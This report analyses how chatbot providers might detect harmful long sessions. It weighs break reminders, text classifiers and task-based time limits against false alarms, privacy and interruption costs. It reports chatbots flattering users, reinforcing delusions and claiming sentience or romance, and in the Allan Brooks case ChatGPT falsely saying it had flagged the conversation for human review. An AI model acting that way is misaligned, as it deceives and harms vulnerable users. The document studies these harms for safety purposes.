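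OpenAI's data on teenagers relate more directly to long sessions. Among teenagers with sessions of more than three hours, over 80% had made at least one request related to learning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek news report. This fits the idea that homework causes many of the false alarms for this age group. But a teenager who asked one question about photosynthesis and then spent three hours on role-play would count towards the 80%. The figure also doesn't show that the sessions were healthy, since a student who is in trouble can still ask for help with schoolwork.

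### What companies have published about their reminders

No company appears to have published the precision of its break reminders. The closest evidence is another OpenAI figure, reported by the Indian Express, that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of their conversations where a reminder appeared. OpenAI offered this as evidence that its measures work.

That is a response rate, and it could be the same whether 2% or 60% of those teenagers were in trouble. The reminder may work better on a student who has finished her homework than on someone in a delusional spiral, who needs it more but may find it harder to stop. The figure also lacks a comparison with similar conversations without a reminder, some of which would have ended within five minutes anyway.

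Precision would not be very hard to measure, because reviewers need to look only at flagged users. In the million-user example, a random sample of 1,000 flagged users would contain about 18 harmed ones, enough for a rough estimate if clinicians could agree on which users were harmed. Recall is much harder to measure, because reviewers would also have to find the harmed users the alarm missed. In the example, these make up about one in 1,600 unflagged users.

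## Signs in the text that separate harmful from healthy long sessions

Chat logs from people who were harmed provide the best evidence on how a detector might distinguish harmful long sessions from healthy ones by what users write. Researchers had a language model search those logs for warning signs and then measured how often it was wrong.

### Chat logs from 19 harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred some of the others. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

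The team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. Because there were too many messages to read by hand, a version of Google's Gemini 3 labelled them. It processed each message with the three before it and scored each code's fit from 0 to 10. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the most sensitive ones needed at least 9.

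The median conversation had only 14 messages, or about seven exchanges, which is shorter than the 13 rounds Anthropic found for a typical blog post. The length of a single conversation therefore doesn't identify a harmed user. But short conversations didn't necessarily cause the harm, since some logs cover more than two years and many of the conversations may have been about work or dinner. The paper gives no separate median for conversations that contained delusions.

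In 18 of the 19 logs, at least one conversation passed 400 messages, so an alarm set at 200 turns would have gone off at some point for those users. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages. But the same alarm may also go off for heavy users who are well, since they may pass 200 turns at some point in two years, as the novelist did in a month. Conversations also didn't always get longer over time. For 4 of the 14 users with more than one conversation, the longest was among their first 6%.

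Daily totals varied just as widely. The busiest log averaged about 208 messages a day over 583 days, counting messages from both the user and the chatbot, while another averaged about 6 a day over 882 days. These averages include quiet periods, so a log could include a few very intense weeks that its average doesn't show.

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, they continued for over 50% longer. This doesn't prove that flirting keeps people talking, because the regression adjusts for how far along the conversation is but not for differences between users, and some people may both flirt more and chat longer.

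The overlap is also a drawback for a detector. If romantic messages mostly occur in long conversations, a company learns less from finding one when it already knows the conversation is long, so it can't just multiply the likelihood ratios of the two signals.

The table shows six of the codes. The third column comes from a test of 20 messages per code, so the figures are rough. The healthy examples are invented.

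| Sign | Average share of that party's messages | Flags that human raters confirmed | Healthy session with a similar sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | An overenthusiastic chatbot reviews a business plan |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | The chatbot plays a robot with feelings |
| User raises metaphysical themes | 19.3% | 8 of 13 | A philosophy student discusses consciousness |
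| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | A novelist writes as one of her characters |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | The user is playing out a romance |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 9 of 10 | Someone has just moved to a new city |

A confirmed flag means only that the message contains the sign. The codes for romantic interest deliberately include role-play between user and chatbot, so even a perfectly accurate labeller would flag a healthy user who enjoys romantic role-play. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to these users and can't be used to classify a chat log as delusional.

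We can't estimate the false-alarm rate from this study either, because it has no healthy comparison group and the team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. So we don't know how often a programmer's five-hour session or a student's week of revision would show the same signs.

### How often the labels are wrong

The researchers checked the model against human judgement on 560 messages, with three raters per message. Agreement between the model and the majority of raters had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a related measure. All three gave the same answer for 413 messages. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore on messages that people also disagree about.

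The model had already flagged half the test messages. The other half were drawn at random, which is closer to what a detector would face. In the random half, the model flagged 49 messages, 19 of them correctly, for a precision of 39%. It missed 6 of the 25 messages that showed the sign, for a recall of 76%, and wrongly flagged 12% of the messages that didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 6.5.

If only one message in 1,000 showed the sign, a flag with that ratio would be correct about once in 155 times. Ordinary conversations might produce fewer false flags than these logs, though, because the logs contain so much talk that comes close to a delusion, which the model is more likely to flag by mistake than a question about a spreadsheet.

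When a sign is rare, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. Two researchers read all 133 messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. The 51 mistakes amount to fewer than 3 for every 10,000 user messages in the logs, but they make up 38% of the flags. For suicidal thoughts, the researchers confirmed 69 of 81 flagged messages. They read only flagged messages, so these counts don't show how many the model missed. For example, it might miss a user who refers to suicide with a euphemism.

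A detector tuned to crisis language would also have found little to flag in most of these users' logs, because someone can believe he has invented faster-than-light travel without mentioning harm to anyone. Only three logs contained at least five confirmed messages about suicidal thoughts, and only two contained that many about violence.

The team needed many rounds of revision to tell role-play apart from sincere statements. The final instructions contain many exceptions, several of them for healthy work. For instance, "recursion" counts as a metaphysical theme because it appears in mystical talk about AI, but not when a user is stuck on recursion in programming. The instructions also give song lyrics as an example of text that does not count as suicidal intent.

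### How delusions build up over a conversation

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same 19 users, looked at sequences of messages. It used the labels for messages that endorse a delusion, meaning that the writer seems to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. It reports a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 for users' messages, and 0.75 and 0.82 for the chatbot's.

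The user figures match 8 correct flags out of 12 and 8 of 10 delusional messages caught in the earlier test, which is very little data. The recall is probably also too high, because half of the 20 messages behind these figures were chosen because the model had flagged them. Across all 28 codes, recall was 96% on the full test but 76% on the random half.

The model labelled 27,677 user messages as delusional, 15.3% of the total. If a third of those labels are wrong, about 9,200 messages that looked sincerely delusional were labelled by mistake, or roughly one in every 20 user messages. An alarm triggered by the first such label would therefore partly detect length, because longer sessions have more chances for a false one. Phang and colleagues acknowledged the same bias in their search for emotional cues.

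Requiring several flags in a row may not prevent false alarms in fiction, because the errors there probably aren't independent. A model that mistakes a character's words for the user's own beliefs once may do so for the next 50 messages, and the result would look like a sustained delusion.

Mehta and colleagues asked whether the chatbot merely echoes the user's delusions or also feeds them. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds that later messages from either side will be delusional too, an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when the user and the chatbot could each influence the other than when the chatbot could not influence the user.

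A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than one chatbot reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the largest influence in the logs was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and this effect halved in about 2.5 replies. New delusional messages arrived before the effect of earlier ones had faded, so the influence could build up over a long exchange.

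This suggests that a detector should check the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, and look for escalation over many turns. In the prime number example, it would track whether the chatbot keeps building on its earlier claims about the pattern. However, the evidence is observational, so finding that one message reliably precedes another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. The statistical model also treats the error-prone labels as correct. Finally, building on earlier replies is normal in fiction, where a chatbot should stay in character throughout the story.

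*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that accumulated text matters. The experiment replayed parts of 18 of these users' real conversations to various models and scored the next reply. Adding 350 earlier messages raised how often models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for similar content in the chatbot's earlier replies. This fits OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

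The signs also depended on the model. Given the same histories, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies in 15.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 50.3%. A detector that relies on the chatbot's replies could therefore stop flagging a user after a model upgrade even if the user's beliefs hadn't changed. A company would have to measure the detector's error rates again for each new model.

### What the detectors would have seen in Allan Brooks's case

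Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, is a real counterpart to the man with the prime numbers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) describes how Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT led him to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The claims then grew far beyond mathematics. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that it urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

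Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchanges took 300 hours, that the delusions lasted about three weeks, and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Adler puts the episode at nearly a month. If all 300 hours fell within the episode, Brooks averaged about 10 to 14 hours a day, depending on which estimate of its length is used.

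OpenAI already had tools that could detect part of the problem. It had developed a set of classifiers with the MIT Media Lab, its partner in the study by Phang and colleagues, and released them in March 2025, two months before the episode. Adler later ran some of them on the transcripts. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. OpenAI had not committed to using these tools in practice.

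The result shows that a classifier can detect such behaviour in a known case, but not how well it separates harmful chats from healthy ones. An agreeable chatbot might also endorse nearly everything the programmer proposes, and some of her proposals would be good. To find the false-alarm rate, someone would have to run the same classifiers on a few thousand ordinary long sessions.

A three-hour session alarm would probably have caught Brooks too, perhaps sooner, since it could have gone off on his first long day, before the text contained much for the classifier to flag. But on its own, the alarm would have looked the same as one for a developer working 16 hours a day with coding agents. The classifier adds a reason for concern by identifying problems in ChatGPT's behaviour, which OpenAI could have corrected without first deciding whether Brooks was ill.

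A break reminder would probably not have been enough for Brooks, who thought the world depended on him. According to Nolan, what helped him was another chatbot, Google's Gemini. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* summarises Adler's recommendations, which include using classifiers and nudging people into new chats.

ChatGPT could not raise an alarm itself. When Brooks asked it to report what had happened, it claimed to have marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this and can't detect whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation.

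### Fiction and sincere belief

Fiction is the hardest case for a text detector, since healthy stories can contain most of the warning signs. The instructions for Moore and colleagues' labeller exclude fiction from the delusion codes, but this only works if the labeller can recognise fiction, and it was given only three earlier messages as context. If the user set up the story 40 messages ago, the text it was given may not show that it is a story.

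Showing the labeller more of the conversation should help with that. It wouldn't settle the cases in which a story turns into a belief. One participant started by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Summaries of the logs describe similar changes:

- A user who was writing a screenplay with the chatbot became attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings for it.
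- Another wrote stories about cosmology and eventually identified the chatbot with one of the mystical beings in them.
- Discussions of science fiction led a third to think they were a character with supernatural powers.

A filter that ignored anything labelled as fiction would have reduced false alarms, but it could have missed these people early on. The instruction to exclude figurative statements, if read literally, might similarly remove much of one conversation in which the user asked the chatbot to disregard reality and the two then talked in obscure metaphors.

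The better clues may appear when the story starts to affect what the user does outside it. The user who believed in their own supernatural powers told the chatbot that they would stop paying the company that kept it "enslaved". Several users devised rituals or coded messages to check that a new session still contained "their" chatbot. A novelist might save notes about a character so that the chatbot can play it consistently, but she would have no reason to test whether the character still existed in a new session.

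Even these clues are uncertain. A wedding with the chatbot can be a scene in a romance or, as in one of the logs, something the user is planning. Nobody has published a test of whether a detector can tell these apart in long stories. Such a test would need logs from both healthy and harmed writers. For now, asking users directly might work better than another classifier, since a novelist can say that she is writing a novel, and someone who believes the character is real may be just as ready to say that.

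### Different false alarms from a clock's

A detector based on session length wrongly flags healthy long sessions. One that analyzes the text can correctly ignore five hours of programming but wrongly flag a ten-minute story about a robot in love. Its mistakes depend mainly on whether healthy users write things that resemble the warning signs, as people often do in fiction, role-play and discussions of religion or consciousness. No study has counted these errors in ordinary use, but fiction is probably a leading source, because researchers have repeatedly had trouble with role-play.

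An invented example shows how the mix could change. Of 10,000 healthy sessions, 300 are fiction, and 60 of those are long. Of the other 9,700 sessions, 440 are long. The text detector wrongly flags half of the fiction sessions and 1% of the others, regardless of length.

| Detector | False alarms from fiction | Other false alarms | Share from fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 60 | 440 | 12% |
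| Text | 150 | 97 | 61% |
| Both must agree | 30 | About 4 | About 87% |

In this example, requiring both a long session and warning signs in the text removes most of the false alarms. Those that remain are still benign long sessions, but nearly all are fiction rather than coding or study. The combined alarm would also miss anyone whose delusional spiral happens in 20 minutes a night.

Real detectors could produce many more or many fewer false alarms. Moore and colleagues say it is still hard to flag conversations without many false positives, and recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people review the messages. Mehta and colleagues rule out using theirs for population screening or automated enforcement, partly because religious, fictional and joking statements may be especially easy to misread. A company could still use a text detector to choose which conversations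 a trained person reads, but on the present evidence it shouldn't conclude that a user is delusional from the detector's output alone.

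## Setting the alarm by type of task

A company could try to reduce false alarms by giving each type of task its own time limit. Three hours of talk about someone's private life would prompt a closer look, but five hours of coding would not. The laws described earlier exempt some work tools as whole products, whereas this method distinguishes between tasks within a single session. On plausible assumptions, it removes most false alarms but misses people who come to harm while they appear to be working.

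### How the method works

A model labels the task based on the last 20 turns or so, and the detector looks up the time limit for that label. If the session is over the limit and a long session of that type could easily be either healthy or harmful, the detector also requires a warning sign in the text before raising an alarm. It repeats the check every few turns because people switch tasks.

```
every 10 turns:
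    task  = classify(last 20 turns)
    hours = active hours in this session
    if hours > limit[task]:
        if task is not ambiguous or warning_sign(recent turns):
            suggest a break
```

The limits below are invented.

| Task | Limit | Second signal required? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 hours | No |
| Writing, research, tutoring | 5 hours | No |
| Fiction | 3 hours | Yes |
| Personal talk | 3 hours | Yes |
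| Unclear | 3 hours | Yes |

With these limits, the programmer in her fifth hour gets no reminder. The man with the prime numbers gets one soon after three hours if the model labels his session "unclear" and the detector picks up the chatbot's extravagant praise. If the model labels it "research", he gets no reminder until hour five, when he gets the same one as any mathematician.

A window of 20 turns may leave out the message that set up a story, but a window of 200 turns would be slow to show that a coding session had turned into something else.

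The designers also have to decide what happens to the clock when the task changes. Suppose the programmer codes for four hours and then talks about her marriage for ten minutes. If the clock covers the whole session, she is over the limit for personal talk as soon as the label changes. If it restarts with each task, the detector waits another three hours before checking for warning signs in someone who drifts into a delusional spiral. The pseudocode uses the whole session and relies on the second signal to avoid flagging the programmer.

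### The probability of harm, given length and task

The method amounts to estimating the probability of harm separately for each task:

odds of harm, given length and task = odds of harm for that task × likelihood ratio of that length for that task

The type of task can affect both how common harm is and how strongly a long session indicates it. Harm may be rarer among people who are coding, and a long coding session may also be weaker evidence of harm because so many healthy ones are long.

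In an invented example, 0.05% of coding users come to harm, and three-hour sessions are twice as common among them as among healthy coding users. A coding user who has a three-hour session then has about a 0.1% chance of harm. Among users who come for personal talk, 1% come to harm, and three-hour sessions are ten times as common among them as among the healthy ones, so the chance after a three-hour session is about 9%.

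A company could choose one probability at which a reminder is worth sending, say 5%, and set each task's limit at the session length where it reaches that probability. Coding might never reach 5%, in which case it would have no limit.

The second signal multiplies the odds again by its likelihood ratio. The company would have to measure that ratio among long sessions of the same task, because some warning signs, such as the romantic messages in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, are linked to length.

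No company has published rates of harm by session length for each type of task, so nobody outside the companies can fill in this formula. Better evidence supports the simpler claim that harm varies by task.

### Evidence that harm varies by task

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, hand moral judgements over to the chatbot, or take actions that don't fit their own values. A small model first screened out conversations such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe".

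Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential was more common and varied greatly by topic. The table is based on a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column gives the share of conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| Topic | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
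|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 9.5% | About 0.57% |
| Society and culture | About 6.2% | About 0.65% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5.6% | About 0.34% |
| Legal and government | About 3% | Under about 0.1% |
| Business and finance | About 1.2% | Under about 0.1% |
| Education, creative arts, science | Under 1% | Under about 0.1% |
| Software development | Near 0% | Under about 0.1% |

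The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for the top three, about 8% for relationships and roughly 5% for each of the other two. With either set of figures, moderate or severe potential is at least eight times as common in conversations about relationships as in those about software.

The screening could have made software look safer than it is, since it removed technical conversations before anyone rated them. In a test on conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down, it wrongly removed 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential. If it wrongly removed the same share in the main sample, and all of those conversations were about software, the software rate would rise by at most about 0.6 percentage points, which is far too little to close the gap.

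The ratings are less reliable. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The model matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. An error of one level can move a conversation from "mild", which the table leaves out, to "moderate", which it includes.

#### Disempowerment and overuse

Disempowerment is a different harm from overuse. Someone who sends a breakup message Claude wrote and regrets it that evening may have been disempowered in ten minutes. A developer who loses sleep for two months over coding agents may have accurate beliefs throughout. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, so the programmer who can't explain her own fix probably wouldn't count as disempowered.

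The two harms overlap in some cases. One group of conversations in the study closely resembles the story of the man with the prime numbers. Over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, users went from uncertainty to claiming they had solved famous problems in physics and mathematics, while Claude called their work a breakthrough. In another group, users compulsively consulted Claude before almost every daily decision, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges. So the topic rates give some information about harmful long sessions, but they can't be used as a rate of harm from overuse.

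The paper doesn't break down its rates by conversation length. Its summaries often mention 15 to 200 or more exchanges, but only for conversations with a problem, so they don't show whether long conversations are riskier than short ones. The rating instructions partly correct for length by taking into account how densely a pattern occurs. A pattern that appears once every five to ten messages counts as dense, while one that appears less than once in 20 generally doesn't count unless the stakes are high or the conversation is very long.

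Limited evidence suggests that the effect of length depends on the subject. Distorted beliefs mostly escalated as a conversation went on, whereas reliance on Claude for moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed at the same level. If that pattern holds more widely, length is a better warning sign of a delusional spiral than of reliance on Claude for relationship advice.

#### A trial that assigned the topic

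In observational data, people who talk about relationships may differ in many other ways from people who write code. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues avoids this problem because it assigned topics at random. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% among participants assigned personal topics and by 5.4% among those who could choose any topic, and hardly changed among those assigned non-personal ones.

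This is good evidence that the subject of a conversation matters, though the conversations lasted only about five minutes a day. But in the trial's earlier result, emotional dependence rose more steeply with time among people assigned non-personal topics, which is a reason not to give practical tasks unlimited time.

### The million-user example, split by task

The alarm in the earlier example flagged 50,825 of a million users, and 900 of those flagged had come to harm. Suppose that 80% of the flagged users were doing work tasks and 20% were having personal conversations, and that 90% of the harmed users were in the personal group.

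| Group | Flagged users | Harmed | Healthy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks | 40,660 | 90 | 40,570 | 0.2% |
| Personal talk | 10,165 | 810 | 9,355 | 8.0% |
| Everyone | 50,825 | 900 | 49,925 | 1.8% |

If the company alerts only users in personal conversations, it sends 80% fewer alerts and misses 10% of the harmed users it would otherwise have caught. Precision rises from 1.8% to 8.0%, but about 11 in 12 alerts still go to healthy people.

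If the company next adds a second signal that appears in 70% of the harmed users in personal talk and 7% of the healthy ones, it alerts 567 harmed users and about 655 healthy ones, a precision of about 46%. But it then misses 933 of the original 1,500 harmed users, or 62%.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

The 20% share for personal talk is a guess. As noted earlier, roughly 6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance, but that figure covers conversations of any length and excludes companionship and venting, so personal talk could well make up more than 6% of long sessions.

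The assumption that 90% of harmed users are in personal conversations matters more. It requires harm to be 36 times as common there as among flagged users doing work tasks. The disempowerment study supports a ratio of at least eight, but it measured a different harm.

| Harmed users in personal talk | Precision, alerting personal talk only | Precision with the second signal | Harmed users alerted with the second signal, of 1,500 |
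|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (harm 36 times as common) | 8.0% | 46% | 567 |
| 67% (8 times as common) | 5.9% | 39% | 420 |
| 20% (equally common) | 1.8% | 15% | 126 |

In the last row, the task label does not improve precision. The company would have done just as well by ignoring 80% of its flagged users at random.

A company that already reads the text could also drop the task label and require the second signal from everyone. If the signal still appeared in 7% of healthy users, precision would be 15%. But warning signs such as declarations of love are presumably rarer in healthy coding sessions. If only 1% of healthy users doing work tasks showed the signal, precision would be 37%, and the company would alert 630 harmed users instead of 567. Much of the benefit attributed to the task label might therefore come from the text signal.

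#### Whether such a signal exists

The assumed second signal is ten times as common among harmed users as among healthy ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. A classifier in *AI Psychosis* (2026) detected delusion-related language with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.88, which gives a higher likelihood ratio of about 16. But the researchers tested it on Reddit posts, half of them delusion-related, and labelled each post by the forum it appeared in. When two people labelled 100 of the posts, they agreed with the forum-based labels only 80% of the time.

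Signs of emotional reliance look much weaker. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%. Even if every harmful conversation contained a sign, an alarm triggered by a single sign would have a precision of about 17% and a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

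The signs appeared in only 9.8% of users' turns, so a rule that requires repeated signs might work better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated ones.

### Where the method breaks

#### Sessions that change task

Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from chatbots usually begins during some other task. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email and starts venting about a colleague, or prepares questions for a doctor and admits to being frightened. Part of their evidence comes from a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. Because this evidence covers only people who ended up in that community, it can't show how often an ordinary task leads there.

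Other studies also find that people use a chatbot for more than one purpose. In the interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 13 of 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third of the ChatGPT users also found emotional support in it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but nearly half of the others still described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". A detector that asked users for their purpose at the start would have mislabelled many of these people.

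Changes within a single session are less well documented. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that counselling or coaching occasionally turns into companionship in longer conversations, but these are all kinds of personal conversation. Drift into grandiose theories may be harder to detect because the subject can stay the same. Allan Brooks's conversations were about mathematics both before and after they became delusional. None of these studies measures how often a session that begins with homework or code turns to personal disclosure.

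Reclassifying every ten turns works well when the subject changes abruptly, but less well when it changes gradually. If 17 of a student's last 20 turns are about chemistry and three are about feeling that nobody would miss her, "tutoring" is still the correct label for the window. A check for signs of crisis therefore has to run on every session, regardless of task or length.

Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots notify users when a conversation moves from task help to emotional support. Such a notice would need no time limit and might reach people earlier. It would also interrupt users who complain about a colleague while writing an email. Nobody has tested whether the notice helps.

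#### Wrong labels and fiction

Many sessions don't fit one label. In the disempowerment study, the shares of conversations about software, education, business, science and creative arts add up to about 135%, so many conversations must have had more than one topic. Even the label "personal advice" is unclear. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, 26% of the Claude users who sought it asked about their careers and 11% about money. Depending on the classifier, a user deciding whether to resign could reasonably get the five-hour limit for research or the three-hour limit for personal talk.

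Labelling errors lower precision considerably because the work group is so large. In the million-user example, suppose the classifier puts 10% of each group in the other. The alarm then misses 81 harmed users whose personal talk was labelled as work, and flags 4,066 people whose work was labelled as personal talk, only 9 of whom are harmed. Precision falls from 8.0% to 5.6% before any second signal is applied.

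The second signal can also give false alarms. One group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues' model rated as severe submission to the chatbot included code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". The model also flagged users who had ordered Claude to call *them* master, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

If fiction gets more time or fewer checks, users who want to avoid interruptions can call their conversation a story. Others may use a story to talk about themselves without meaning to hide anything. Sharma and colleagues describe long role-plays about abuse and self-harm in which it was unclear what the themes meant to the user personally. Two of these users briefly revealed real distress or said they were using the role-play to work through trauma.

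Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by removing 41 of 155 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, which their lead authors identified by hand. A company with millions of users would have to use a model to identify such transcripts.

#### Harmed people who are working

In the example, the 90 harmed users doing work tasks get no alert, however bad their situation. They could include the people on Reddit who described compulsive questioning as research, or a developer who hasn't slept properly in weeks.

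The argument for a high limit on coding relies largely on a study that was not designed to detect this kind of harm. If the company wants to detect lost sleep, and coders lose as much sleep as people having personal conversations, the last row of the table on assumptions applies. Ignoring work tasks would then make the alarm miss 80% of the harmed users it had caught, without improving its precision. A high limit for coding is safer than no limit, but counting late nights over several weeks would probably be more useful than either.

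#### Privacy

Unlike an alarm based only on time, this method requires a model to read what people write, and it examines the most private conversations most closely. In the example, the company would search the personal conversations of 9,355 healthy people for warning signs in order to find 567 harmed ones.

A company could start reading a session only after it passes the shortest time limit. In the example, the company would then read sessions from about 5% of users instead of all of them, although it would still have to read the rest to check for signs of crisis. The company could also delete each label as soon as it has decided whether to send a reminder, since a stored record of "personal talk, warning sign present" could reveal a lot about someone's health.

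Detection doesn't always require sending the text to another company. Nguyen and colleagues used only models they ran themselves to analyze the donated conversations, and found that openly available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 signs of overreliance in at least one setup.

### The nearest tested systems

There seems to be no published test of a session-length alarm with limits set by task. Anthropic said in its summary of the disempowerment study that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and so could miss patterns that develop over time.

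The most similar tool that has been field-tested is a browser extension described by Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Nudges*. After each reply, the extension sends the latest exchange and some recent history to an outside model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's. That model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and a chatbot's claims to have human feelings, but not prolonged use. If it finds a problem, a small label appears under the reply, and the user can open or ignore it.

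Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. They found it useful and not very disruptive, and nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but greater awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. The results suggest people will tolerate warnings based on the text of their conversations, at least when they have agreed to a study, but they don't show that such warnings would get anyone to stop.

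An older design by Terzimehic and colleagues, listed in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), comes closer to the purpose of the task label. It gradually obscures the screen after "prolonged unintended use". This should affect someone who meant to ask one question and is still chatting three hours later, but not the programmer, who intends to spend her afternoon on the bug.

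A fair test of the task method would run four alarms on the same long sessions: one based on time alone, one on time and task labels, one on time and a text signal, and one on all three. Users and clinicians would then judge which sessions were harmful. If the alarm using time and a text signal did as well as the one using all three, a company could drop the task labels and avoid the errors they introduce.

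## What a needless reminder costs, and when it is worth sending

Any of these alarms would send many of its reminders to people who are well. Each reminder takes a little time and can break someone's concentration. Healthy users may also learn to dismiss reminders unread, feel judged, or switch reminders off and then not get one when they need it. Researchers have measured the lost time and errors from interruptions fairly well, though not with chatbots. The other effects are harder to estimate.

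### Lost time and errors

Even an interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 students repeat a fixed sequence of seven small tasks, such as judging whether a character was red or yellow. About every six tasks, the students had to type a few characters into a box. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they went to the wrong task next, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The effect appeared only on the first task after the interruption.

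Reading and dismissing a pop-up takes about as long. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*, users have to click or tap through ChatGPT's reminder to continue. But the students' screens didn't show which task came next, whereas a chat leaves the last exchange in view. A break reminder also appears far less often, perhaps once in three hours. The programmer is most at risk if the pop-up appears partway through a sequence, such as when she has changed a setting in three of five files.

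Interruptions can also make writing worse. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, 54 students each outlined and wrote three essays. Quality was lower when they were interrupted during outlining or writing than when they worked uninterrupted, and interruptions during writing also made the essays shorter. A reminder might affect a novelist similarly, although one in an evening is a much milder interruption than those in the study.

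In a simulated office task, by contrast, people worked faster when interrupted. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, mostly German students, to answer three batches of 12 emails as if they were human resources managers. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" contacted them with a question about every two minutes. The uninterrupted batch took 22.8 minutes and the other two took 20.3 and 20.6, not counting time spent on the interruptions. People made no more errors when interrupted, though they wrote slightly less.

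Their average stress also rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and her co-authors suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. A company that measured only how fast users finished their work would miss this strain. But one reminder in an afternoon should cause much less of it than a question every two minutes.

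#### Where the popular figures come from

Articles about interruptions often misreport a 23-minute figure from observations of office workers as the time people need to recover from an interruption. UC Irvine's *Forbes* excerpt, for example, gives it as "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus" on the original task.

Mark (2008), in *The Challenges of Multitasking*, reports on 36 people whom her team followed for about three days each, timing every activity to the second. They resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, which includes the time they spent on an average of 1.92 other tasks. Mark told Gallup that she guessed this was "not so long", and that the difficulty was having to find one's place again after about two other tasks. A pop-up that the programmer dismisses doesn't give her another task, so the figure doesn't apply to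 it.

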